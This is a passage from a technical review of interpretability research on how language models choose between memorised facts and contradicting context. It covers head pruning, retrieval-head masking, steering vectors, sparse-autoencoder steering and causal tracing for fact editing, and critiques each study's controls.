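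To find the cause, the researchers first removed the MLPs at the subject's position (the tokens of the name or picture), five layers at a time. With pictures, this moved the models strongly towards the false answer, so the MLPs had been supporting recall. Removing them had much less effect with names.

This could be because MLPs always contribute less for names, or because the false sentence had already switched off their contribution. To distinguish these, the researchers blocked the subject's attention to the false sentence from the first layer up to a chosen one. With names, the preference shifted sharply towards memory. When they repeated the block but held the MLP outputs at the subject to their values from the unblocked run, most of the shift disappeared. With pictures, neither intervention had much effect.

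Paraselli and colleagues conclude that, for names, early attention to the false sentence suppresses the MLPs that would normally recall the fact. A model takes more layers to work out what a picture shows, so the suppression comes too late. To test this, they took the picture's vectors from a late layer of a run without the false sentence and inserted them at the first layer. As expected, the rate of memorised answers fell to near the rate for names.

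"Suppresses" may be too specific, though. The researchers measured the log-probability of the memorised answer minus that of the false answer, which changes in the same way whether the MLPs stop adding "France" or start adding "Japan". The experiment shows that MLPs pass on much of the false sentence's effect, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Either way, the result weakens the claim that heads carry the memory in these models and strengthens the claim that attention helps control which answer the model gives. It also places part of that control at the subject, well before the late heads write to the last position. Jin and colleagues had identified those late heads as the pivotal point.

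PH3's scores can't detect this kind of control. With all the other heads frozen, nothing that a head writes at "France" can reach the last position, so a head that acts only there scores exactly zero. (Paraselli and colleagues blocked every head in a range of layers, so they don't identify individual heads that a better score should find.)

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives heads a larger role in conflicts where a picture contradicts the model's memory. Removing the heads that promoted the memorised answer changed between 68% and 96% of memory-based answers, depending on the model, while removing groups of MLPs changed between 11% and 74%. Answers based on the picture hardly changed in either case. The paper takes this to mean that heads determine whether the model answers from memory or from the picture, and that MLPs amplify the memorised answer. But removing the heads would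 also change memory-based answers if the heads only carried the memorised answer from wherever the model stored it. Removing MLPs had less effect in larger models, which the paper treats as support for its interpretation, but larger models may instead spread recall over more MLPs, so that removing one group matters less.

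## Masking the heads that look up facts in long documents

The methods so far rank heads by how much they affect the model's preference between two answers. Another approach records where each head attends while the model copies a fact from a long text, with no competing answer involved. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, call the heads found this way *retrieval heads*. (This is a different Wu from the one who compared circuits across templates.) A system that answers from documents presumably depends on these heads, so it matters whether they are the same heads that people prune to make a model ignore a false sentence.

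### Scoring heads by what they copy

The test hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asks about it. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. The researchers checked that the model couldn't answer from memory, so there is no knowledge conflict. As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's largest attention weight is on that same token in the needle. Then

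retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that is credited with seven tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.7. The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at ten depths. They counted any head that scored above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, fewer than 1% scored above 0.5, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero.

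The score depends only on where a head attends, not on what it writes. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, a copy-suppression head, makes the word it attends to less likely. If the model outputs that word anyway, a head like this is still counted as having copied it. A high score therefore only suggests that a head helps with retrieval, and masking (pruning) the head tests whether it does.

### What the model loses

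Wu and colleagues masked the 20 highest-scoring heads in a version of Llama-2-7B trained for long texts. The model's score on the needle test fell to 63.6, compared with 94.7 when they masked 20 random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, all the models they tested this way scored below 50. As more heads were masked, the models went from leaving out part of the needle, such as the sandwich, to inventing answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

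The researchers then tried other tasks on Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Task | No masking | 50 retrieval heads | 100 retrieval heads | 50 random heads | 100 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news articles | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| School mathematics, written reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| Exam questions, written reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
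| Exam questions, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

The news articles were recent enough that the model had to read them to answer the questions. Masking retrieval heads made these answers much worse, while masking random heads had almost no effect. The exam questions mostly test memorised knowledge, and neither kind of masking made much difference when the model answered them directly.

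Written reasoning got worse because the model has to keep looking back at the question and at its own earlier steps. With 100 retrieval heads masked, it made up prices for trousers and shoes even though the question had stated them. But masking 100 random heads also cut the mathematics score by more than half, so only part of the drop is specific to retrieval heads. On a third reasoning dataset, MuSiQue, masking retrieval heads lowered the score only from 11.4 to between 9 and 10.

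### Using 16 heads as an index

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, use such heads to search documents. A model normally stores the keys and values of every token it has read, in every layer, so that later tokens can attend to them. For Llama-3.1-8B this *cache* takes 16 gigabytes for a document of about 128,000 tokens. HeadMem replaces it with something much smaller:

1. Once per model, measure how much attention each head puts on the answer when it processes a question. Keep the top 16 of the model's 1,024 heads.
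2. Once per document, store compressed copies of the keys that those heads use.
3. For each question, let the 16 heads score every position in the document, and have the model reread the best 2,048 tokens.

The index takes up 56 megabytes, about 1/290 the size of the cache. On a benchmark with eight questions per document, HeadMem scored 72.1 at 128,000 tokens, and the full cache scored 69.4. Four methods that shrink the cache before seeing the questions scored between 7 and 10. At 32,000 tokens, the full cache scored higher, with 83.8 to HeadMem's 74.0.

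The heads mostly find places that share words with the question. In Llama they tend to attend to the token after a match, much like induction heads. Matching words fails when the answer requires following a chain of statements, because the later statements share no words with the question. On such chains at 128,000 tokens, HeadMem scored 35.8. The score rose to 98.8 when Ma and colleagues added all the relevant statements to the selection, showing that the model could combine the statements once it had them.

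### How good is the random-head control?

Ma and colleagues also masked the detected heads while the model used its ordinary full cache on documents of 32,000 tokens. For comparison, they drew many random sets of heads, taking each head from the same layer as the detected head it replaced.

| Model and number of heads masked | No masking | Detected heads | Random sets, median | Random sets, range |
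|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 | 52.6–85.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 | 37.8–70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 | 52.8–71.2 |

The detected heads clearly matter more than typical heads in the same layers, but in Llama, masking 3 of the 23 random sets of 16 heads did at least as much damage as masking the detected heads. The five most harmful random sets each contained one of two heads in layer 8. The detection method had missed one of these, head 8.9, yet masking it alone lowered the score by 17 points, 60% of the loss from masking all 16 detected heads. A head can evidently be essential for reading a document without attending much to the answer.

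This control is much stricter than the ones in most of the knowledge-conflict studies. Yu and colleagues reported no control for head 15.7, Jin and colleagues compared the heads that PH3 prunes with heads chosen by gradient, and Pandere and colleagues used random heads from the late layers. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) recommends several random sets matched by layer, because a single or unmatched set can't separate the effect of a head's depth from that of the particular head. With only one random set, Ma and colleagues would have had about a one in eight chance of concluding that their 16 heads in Llama had no more effect than random heads.

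The same paper also reports that the masking code had silently stopped working in an early run, and the results looked just like a real finding of no effect. The researchers now check that masking changes the model's output before they interpret any results.

The 64-head row is relevant to PH3, which usually prunes 5% of heads, or about 51 in a model with 1,024. Masking 64 random heads lowered Llama's score by 34 points at the median, so some side effects of pruning that many heads may have little to do with which heads PH3 chose. Pruning an equal number of random heads as a control would help separate those effects from the ones caused by PH3's choice.

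But even a good random control doesn't show what a head does. Head 8.9 would pass as a "retrieval head" on this test, and so would any head that the model needs for nearly everything. Testing whether a head is specific to retrieval requires a second task that shouldn't depend on retrieval, such as the exam questions that Mistral answered directly.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trains a model to prefer its own answers to those of a copy whose retrieval heads are masked. Overall, this improved performance on long documents more than training against copies with random heads or only non-retrieval heads masked.

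### How stable is the set?

Further training seems to leave the set of retrieval heads mostly intact. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between the retrieval scores of base models and those of models derived from them. Correlations between families were close to zero, but we would expect that even if every family had equivalent heads, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and head 5 in a Llama layer need not correspond to head 5 in a Qwen layer.

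The set also carries over fairly well between kinds of text. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on real and on artificial documents. On multi-step questions, the heads from the real data included at least 76% of those from each artificial dataset, under a lenient definition that counted any head with a score above zero.

*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found similar rankings of retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B across English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans. The "retrieval-transition" heads, which help the model express in the target language what it has found, were mostly different from the retrieval heads. In English, German and Swahili, the top 15 heads of each type had only 2 in common.

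However, overlap can be a misleading measure of stability. Ma and colleagues repeated their detection three times on Llama, and each new set shared 11 heads with the original 16. Two of the sets worked about as well as the original. The third, selected without ordinary reading-comprehension questions, scored 19.0 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.4 for the original on the same documents. It lacked the original set's top two heads, both in layer 2. In a separate test, the better of those two could find answers almost as well alone as all 16 heads together.

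The active heads also change from one token to the next. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copy from the needle at a typical step, but 238 do so at some point. Masking the heads active at each step did far more damage than masking a similar number from a fixed list. The comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers first let the model produce each token and then masked the heads that had attended to it. Like the lists that Pham and colleagues tailored to each fact, a set that changes with every token is hard to use for control.

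### Are these the same as context heads?

No published study seems to have compared retrieval heads with the heads that path patching selects. On the France prompt, a head that reads "Rome" and copies it to the output should do well on both measures, so some overlap is likely. But there are at least three ways for the lists to differ:

- A copy-suppression head can get a high retrieval score but a *negative* context score.
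- The top heads in HeadMem are in layer 2 of 32, so they probably affect the answer mainly through later heads. PH3 freezes those later heads and would give the early ones little credit.
- Some heads may retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that Wu and colleagues' score can miss these, because it requires an exact copy.

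Even methods based on attention disagree with each other. Another study chose five heads in Llama-3.1-8B for searching an agent's memory, and only one of them is among HeadMem's 16. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compared retrieval heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with "contextual heads", which it describes as controlling the model's overall attention. The two top-20 lists shared only five heads, though that is well above the 0.6 expected by chance among 672 heads.

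To settle the question for a given model, a researcher could compute both scores, then mask the heads unique to each list in turn and see which abilities suffer. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) did this for two other kinds of head, whose scores were correlated although the top heads barely overlapped.

### The cost to reading

The best evidence on what such pruning would cost comes from Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*. They masked retrieval heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct, using Wu and colleagues' score to choose them, and tested the model on passages with false answers as well as true ones. Masking just ten heads, about 1% of the total, had these effects:

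| Task | No masking | 10 retrieval heads | 10 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the false answer from an altered passage | 60.6% | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| Gives the right answer from a true passage | 69.7% | 64.3% | 69.5% |
| Follows all the instructions in a prompt | 70.2% | 62.7% | 68.6% |

Without any passage, the masked model answered questions from the same source almost as well as before (28.8% against 29.0%). So masking reduced the influence of false passages while barely affecting recall, which is what someone defending against false text would want.

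But the model also got worse at using true passages and following instructions. The 5-point drop on true passages probably understates how much worse it got at reading, because it can sometimes answer from memory when it fails to find the answer in the passage. It can't do that for facts it never learned. On Wu and colleagues' news articles, masking 100 heads lowered the score by 23 points. Masking therefore does the most harm on documents that contain new information, which are the ones most worth retrieving.

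Masking more heads did little more to keep the model from repeating the false answer in the passage. The model gave that answer 43% to 47% of the time with anywhere from 10 to 80 retrieval heads masked, and 39% of the time with 100 masked. These figures don't show how many of the other answers came from memory and how many were simply wrong.

The timing of the masking may also matter. In models that take images as well as text, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) found that masking retrieval heads throughout did more harm than masking them only while the model generated its answer. PH3-style pruning switches heads off throughout. Switching them off only during the answer might preserve more of the model's ability to process the context, but it might also do less to keep a false sentence there from affecting the answer.

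Gema and colleagues wanted the opposite result, a model that sticks more closely to its documents, and they used the damaged model as a bad example. DeCoRe runs the normal and masked models side by side and favours tokens that the normal model finds more likely:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · log P(normal model) − α · log P(masked model)

The factor α grows when the normal model is less certain. This raised the share of answers taken from the altered passages from 60.6% to 66.1% and slightly improved accuracy on true passages. Context-aware decoding, which subtracts the output of a run without the passage instead of one without the heads, did better on the altered passages, at 74.2%.

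## Steering the whole model state instead of choosing heads

Since every head writes to the residual stream, a researcher can change the stream directly instead of searching for heads. The researcher usually adds a fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, to the stream after a chosen layer and at chosen tokens, and the later layers run as usual on the result. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the tokens and the strength of the vector. As with pruning, success doesn't prove that the model normally selects between memory and context at that place.

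### A vector from relevant and irrelevant sentences

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a steering vector from 7,642 items covering 27 relations. Each item has a question and two possible contexts that name the same false answer. One question asks which continent Elkhorn Ridge is on (it is in Antarctica). The relevant context claims that the ridge is in the Americas. The irrelevant one calls the Americas a popular source of heirloom seeds, which gives the model no reason to copy the word. The vector is the difference between the average states:

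v = average state with irrelevant context − average state with relevant context

new state = old state + α · v

A positive α should push the model towards memory, and a negative α towards copying. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in both directions. They tested on questions for which the model could produce either answer, depending on the context.

The tests of steering towards memory used prompts that asserted the false answer, and on these the unsteered models almost never gave the memorised answer. The tests of steering towards copying used prompts that mentioned the false answer only in passing, such as "Official logs include the Americas entry." On these, the unsteered models gave the memorised answer 30% to 50% of the time and almost never copied the false one. The table shows the best result over all layers on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works,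 with the vector added at the false answer's tokens. The main results apparently come from prompts with the question first.

| Model and order | Memorised answer, α = 30 | Copied answer, α = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, main result | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B, main result | 74% | 46% |
| Gemma2-2B, context first | 54% | 3% |
| T5Gemma-2B, context first | 70% | 21% |
| OLMo-2 1B, context first | 52% | 8% |

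Steering produced recall more often than copying in every row, although the paper's subtitle is "Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall". The subtitle's claim is based on how strong the steering had to be, how much it raised *perplexity* (a measure of how improbable the generated text is), and where it worked. Inducing copying took a tenth of the strength and raised perplexity only slightly. It also worked when the researchers added the vector at the subject or at the last token. Inducing recall came with sharp spikes in perplexity and worked only at the false answer's tokens. At the other two positions, steering reduced copying without restoring the memorised answer.

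The tenfold difference in strength is approximate because the researchers tested no strengths between 3 and 30. They also computed a separate vector for each layer. Steering toward recall worked best in early layers (layer 6 in Gemma), while steering toward copying worked best around layers 10 to 12. Residual stream vectors usually get longer with depth, so a strength of 30 in an early layer doesn't necessarily disturb the model ten times as much as a strength of 3 in a middle layer.

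A strength of 30 is large, though, since a strength of 1 already covers the whole average difference between the two kinds of context, and that was too weak to change the answers. At 30, the vector may make the false answer unreadable, which would be closer to deleting "Rome" from the prompt than to changing how the model chooses between Rome and Paris. The attention patterns fit this explanation, since later layers attended less to the false answer and more to the subject. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same tokens would help distinguish the two explanations, but Farahani and colleagues don't report that control.

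The context-first results point the same way. Gemma and OLMo read only from left to right, so when the context comes first, the state at the false answer can't yet contain anything about whether it answers the question. Copying was hard to induce there, as one would expect if the vector normally marks a word as relevant to the question. Recall still worked on more than half of the questions, and hiding a word doesn't depend on knowing the question. (T5Gemma has an encoder that reads the prompt in both directions, which may be why it copied more than the other two.)

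### One direction in the middle of the network

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the choice itself. Their prompts contain a paragraph that supports a false answer, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use nothing else. An item counts as correct only if the model gives the memorised answer under one instruction *and* the context's answer under the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the procedure was:

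1. Fine-tune the instruction-following version on 2,048 examples so that it obeys both instructions.
2. Run the same question with each instruction and swap the attention blocks' outputs at the last token between the runs. Swapping layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction.
3. Take the residual stream after layer 16 and train a single direction *u*, leaving the model's weights fixed, so that swapping only the component along *u* switches the answer.
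4. Delete the instruction from the prompt and set that component by hand, to 6 for context or −6 for memory.

In symbols, the last step is

new state = old state − (u · old state) u + c u

where *c* is the chosen value. If a state starts with a component of 4, setting it to −6 moves it by 10, and if it starts at −5 the same setting moves it by only 1. A steering vector would move both states by the same amount.

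When the researchers set this one number, the fine-tuned model got both answers right on 83% of items, compared with 95% when it read the instruction instead. The same direction worked in the version of Llama they hadn't fine-tuned, scoring 73%, well above that model's score with instructions. In the base model, it scored 0% without examples in the prompt, but with ten examples it did better than in the fine-tuned model. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

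This comes closer than any list of heads to showing where a model chooses between memory and context. The context's answer had a low probability until after layer 24, so the signal in layers 12 to 16 probably determines which answer the later layers retrieve, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small determine which name the name movers copy. The order is less clear for the memorised answer, because the attention blocks mainly bring it in between layers 13 and 18. PH3's scores leave out such indirect effects, so heads that only set this signal would score low.

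The direction was trained to switch answers, so the 83% is only weak evidence that the model normally uses it. The models' unsteered values along the direction are better evidence. They differed between the two instructions, and differed more in the models that followed instructions better (a correlation of 0.91 across versions of Llama). But this comparison used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show that the same signal explains why an unsteered model answers "Rome" to the France prompt, which contains none. Minder and colleagues suggest testing whether the direction affects instruction-following more generally.

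Steering also worked better when the model could copy the answer directly. In one arithmetic test, the context declares that 5 = 9 and the question asks for (5 + 1) / 2, so a model that follows the context should compute (9 + 1) / 2 and answer 5. Models were worse at this than at repeating a false result stated in the context.

### Removing some features and adding others

A third method, SpARE, uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) sorted conflict prompts by which source the model had followed and picked the features that best predicted that source. To steer the model, they subtract the features associated with the unwanted source and add those associated with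 the wanted one, at the last prompt token in a few layers.

On NQ-Swap, the dataset of passages with altered answers, this steering raised Llama3-8B's memorised answers from 27% to 48% and its context answers from 43% to 78%. Putting suitable examples in the prompt did nearly as well, with 44% and 73%.

Zhao and colleagues also tried each half of the method alone. Subtracting features without adding any scored zero in both directions, so the model produced neither answer. PH3, by contrast, usually leaves the model able to answer, even though it only prunes heads and adds nothing. One possible reason for the difference is that the subtracted features help the model answer from either source, while other heads can still supply an answer after pruning.

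### Is recall harder to induce than copying?

Yu and colleagues found that scaling one head moved Pythia-1.4b easily towards the prompt but hardly at all towards memory. Zhao and colleagues also found that every method they tested was less effective at steering towards memory. However, PH3 raised memory use on capitals to 94%. Because the experiments start from very different rates, the table also gives the share of the possible gain that each one achieved, so going from 50% to 75% counts as half.

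| Intervention | Towards memory | Share of possible gain | Towards context | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head scaled, Pythia-1.4b | 43% → 50% | 12% | 26% → 86% | 81% |
| PH3, capitals, eight models | 50% → 94% | 87% | 50% → 89% | 77% |
| Steering vector, Gemma2-2B | about 0 → 66% | 66% | about 0 → 34% | 34% |
| SpARE, Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap | 27% → 48% | 28% | 43% → 78% | 61% |

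The first two rows differ most obviously in the number of heads. If many heads copy from the prompt, reversing one leaves the others copying, whereas PH3 can prune dozens at once. Scaling up one memory head is similarly limited, since the head can only write more of what it already writes.

The prompts also differ. Jin and colleagues kept only countries whose capital the model could name, and used one short false sentence. Farahani and colleagues told their models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so steering towards memory had to work against an instruction as well as a false claim. In their test of copying, the context didn't answer the question, so a model that said "Americas" after a sentence about official logs had repeated a word without following any claim. PH3's advantage is also partly specific to capitals, the relation used to choose its heads. On the other three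 relations, it was clearly better at making models use the context than at making them use memory.

Farahani et al. and Zhao et al. scored responses by exact match with the expected answer. This makes recall look harder than it is, because the prompt contains the exact wording of the false answer, while a model that recalls the true one may phrase it differently and get no credit.

Two results suggest that recall is not always hard to restore. Minder and colleagues required both answers to be right, so their 83% means that steering towards memory worked on at least 83% of items, even after a whole paragraph supporting the false answer. JuICE, which amplifies or reverses a few heads, made Gemma-2B nearly as accurate after a false passage as without one. Whether recall is harder to induce than copying seems to depend on the intervention and the test. A weak intervention probably does induce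 copying more easily, because the model only has to repeat an answer already in the prompt.

### Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Steering at a layer can succeed even if the model doesn't normally make its choice there. Researchers who edited a model's weights to replace a stored fact commonly looked for the layers that hold the fact and then edited those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that such edits can also succeed at other layers.

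To find the layers, they used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the subject's tokens so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. To edit, they mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by

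rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

They did this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each fact at several layers. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, these facts should have been easier to rewrite. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

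ROME worked almost everywhere, though, with average scores above 96% in every tested layer except the last. That left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Success varied more, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when they copied the tracing setup by training the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

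Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit can override what other layers contribute. If early MLPs add "Paris" at "France", a later MLP can still add enough "Rome" to outweigh it. The researchers don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong. Tracing shows where the information normally is, which can differ from where an edit would be effective.

Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between a layer's tracing results and the success of edits to that layer was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. These figures compare averages across layers, which is an easier test than predicting success for each fact.

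Tracing can also give unstable results. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. These are only a few examples, but a result that varies this much with wording can't show precisely which layer to edit.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses localisation to choose which layers to train. It trained models to correct mistakes they had made as agents, either throughout the network or only in the layers that a causal test had picked out. In a Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It did slightly worse on the main measure (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better) but preserved more of the model's existing abilities. Two rules for predicting when restricted training would work better both failed on other model families.

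### From editing layers to pruning heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, applied the argument to attention heads. They started from an earlier result in which steering 16 of a model's 1,024 heads made its answers more truthful. A simple classifier had selected the heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. With the original steering method, the selected heads did far better than 16 random sets of the same size. Most researchers studying knowledge conflicts would count passing this control as a success.

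Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning all the attention layers' output matrices, but editing the random sets often worked just as well. They also trained edits at 24 random single heads, and five of these matched the fine-tuned model. The original method had apparently favoured the selected heads because it used the same statistics to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors.

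Each edit adds a trained vector to the chosen head's output, but the strength of the edit depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The edits are therefore less local than "a single head" suggests. The chosen head is mainly a place to write to the residual stream, and the edit can work even if that head contains no information about truth.

Pruning can't do this, because it adds nothing. If a head writes nothing relevant to the France prompt, setting its output to zero won't turn "Rome" into "Paris", except through side effects such as the change in normalisation. Suppressing random late-layer heads made almost no difference in Pandere and colleagues' experiments, whereas Wang and Veitch's random heads worked well once they had trained edits for them. So the strong form of the argument, that the location hardly matters, doesn't apply to pruning. Scaling falls between pruning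 and trained edits. Multiplying a head's output by −6.8 can make it write far more than it normally does, but only along the directions it already uses.

Heads may also be harder to edit than MLPs with simpler methods. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that amplifying something an attention layer already writes had the intended effect in 88% to 91% of trials. Installing a new behaviour was harder because attention averages over many positions, which dilutes the new content. The installation worked once the edit also changed the queries and keys, which determine the positions the layer attends to. Wang and Veitch avoided the dilution by adding their vectors after the averaging.

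A weaker form of the argument applies to pruning, because a head's path patching score needn't match the effect of removing the head. An analysis like Hase and colleagues' could measure this mismatch for PH3 by pruning each head separately and checking how well its score predicts the effect after controlling for layer. If the layer alone predicted the effect nearly as well as the layer and score together, most of the scoring of individual heads would be unnecessary. Jin and colleagues don't report this comparison.
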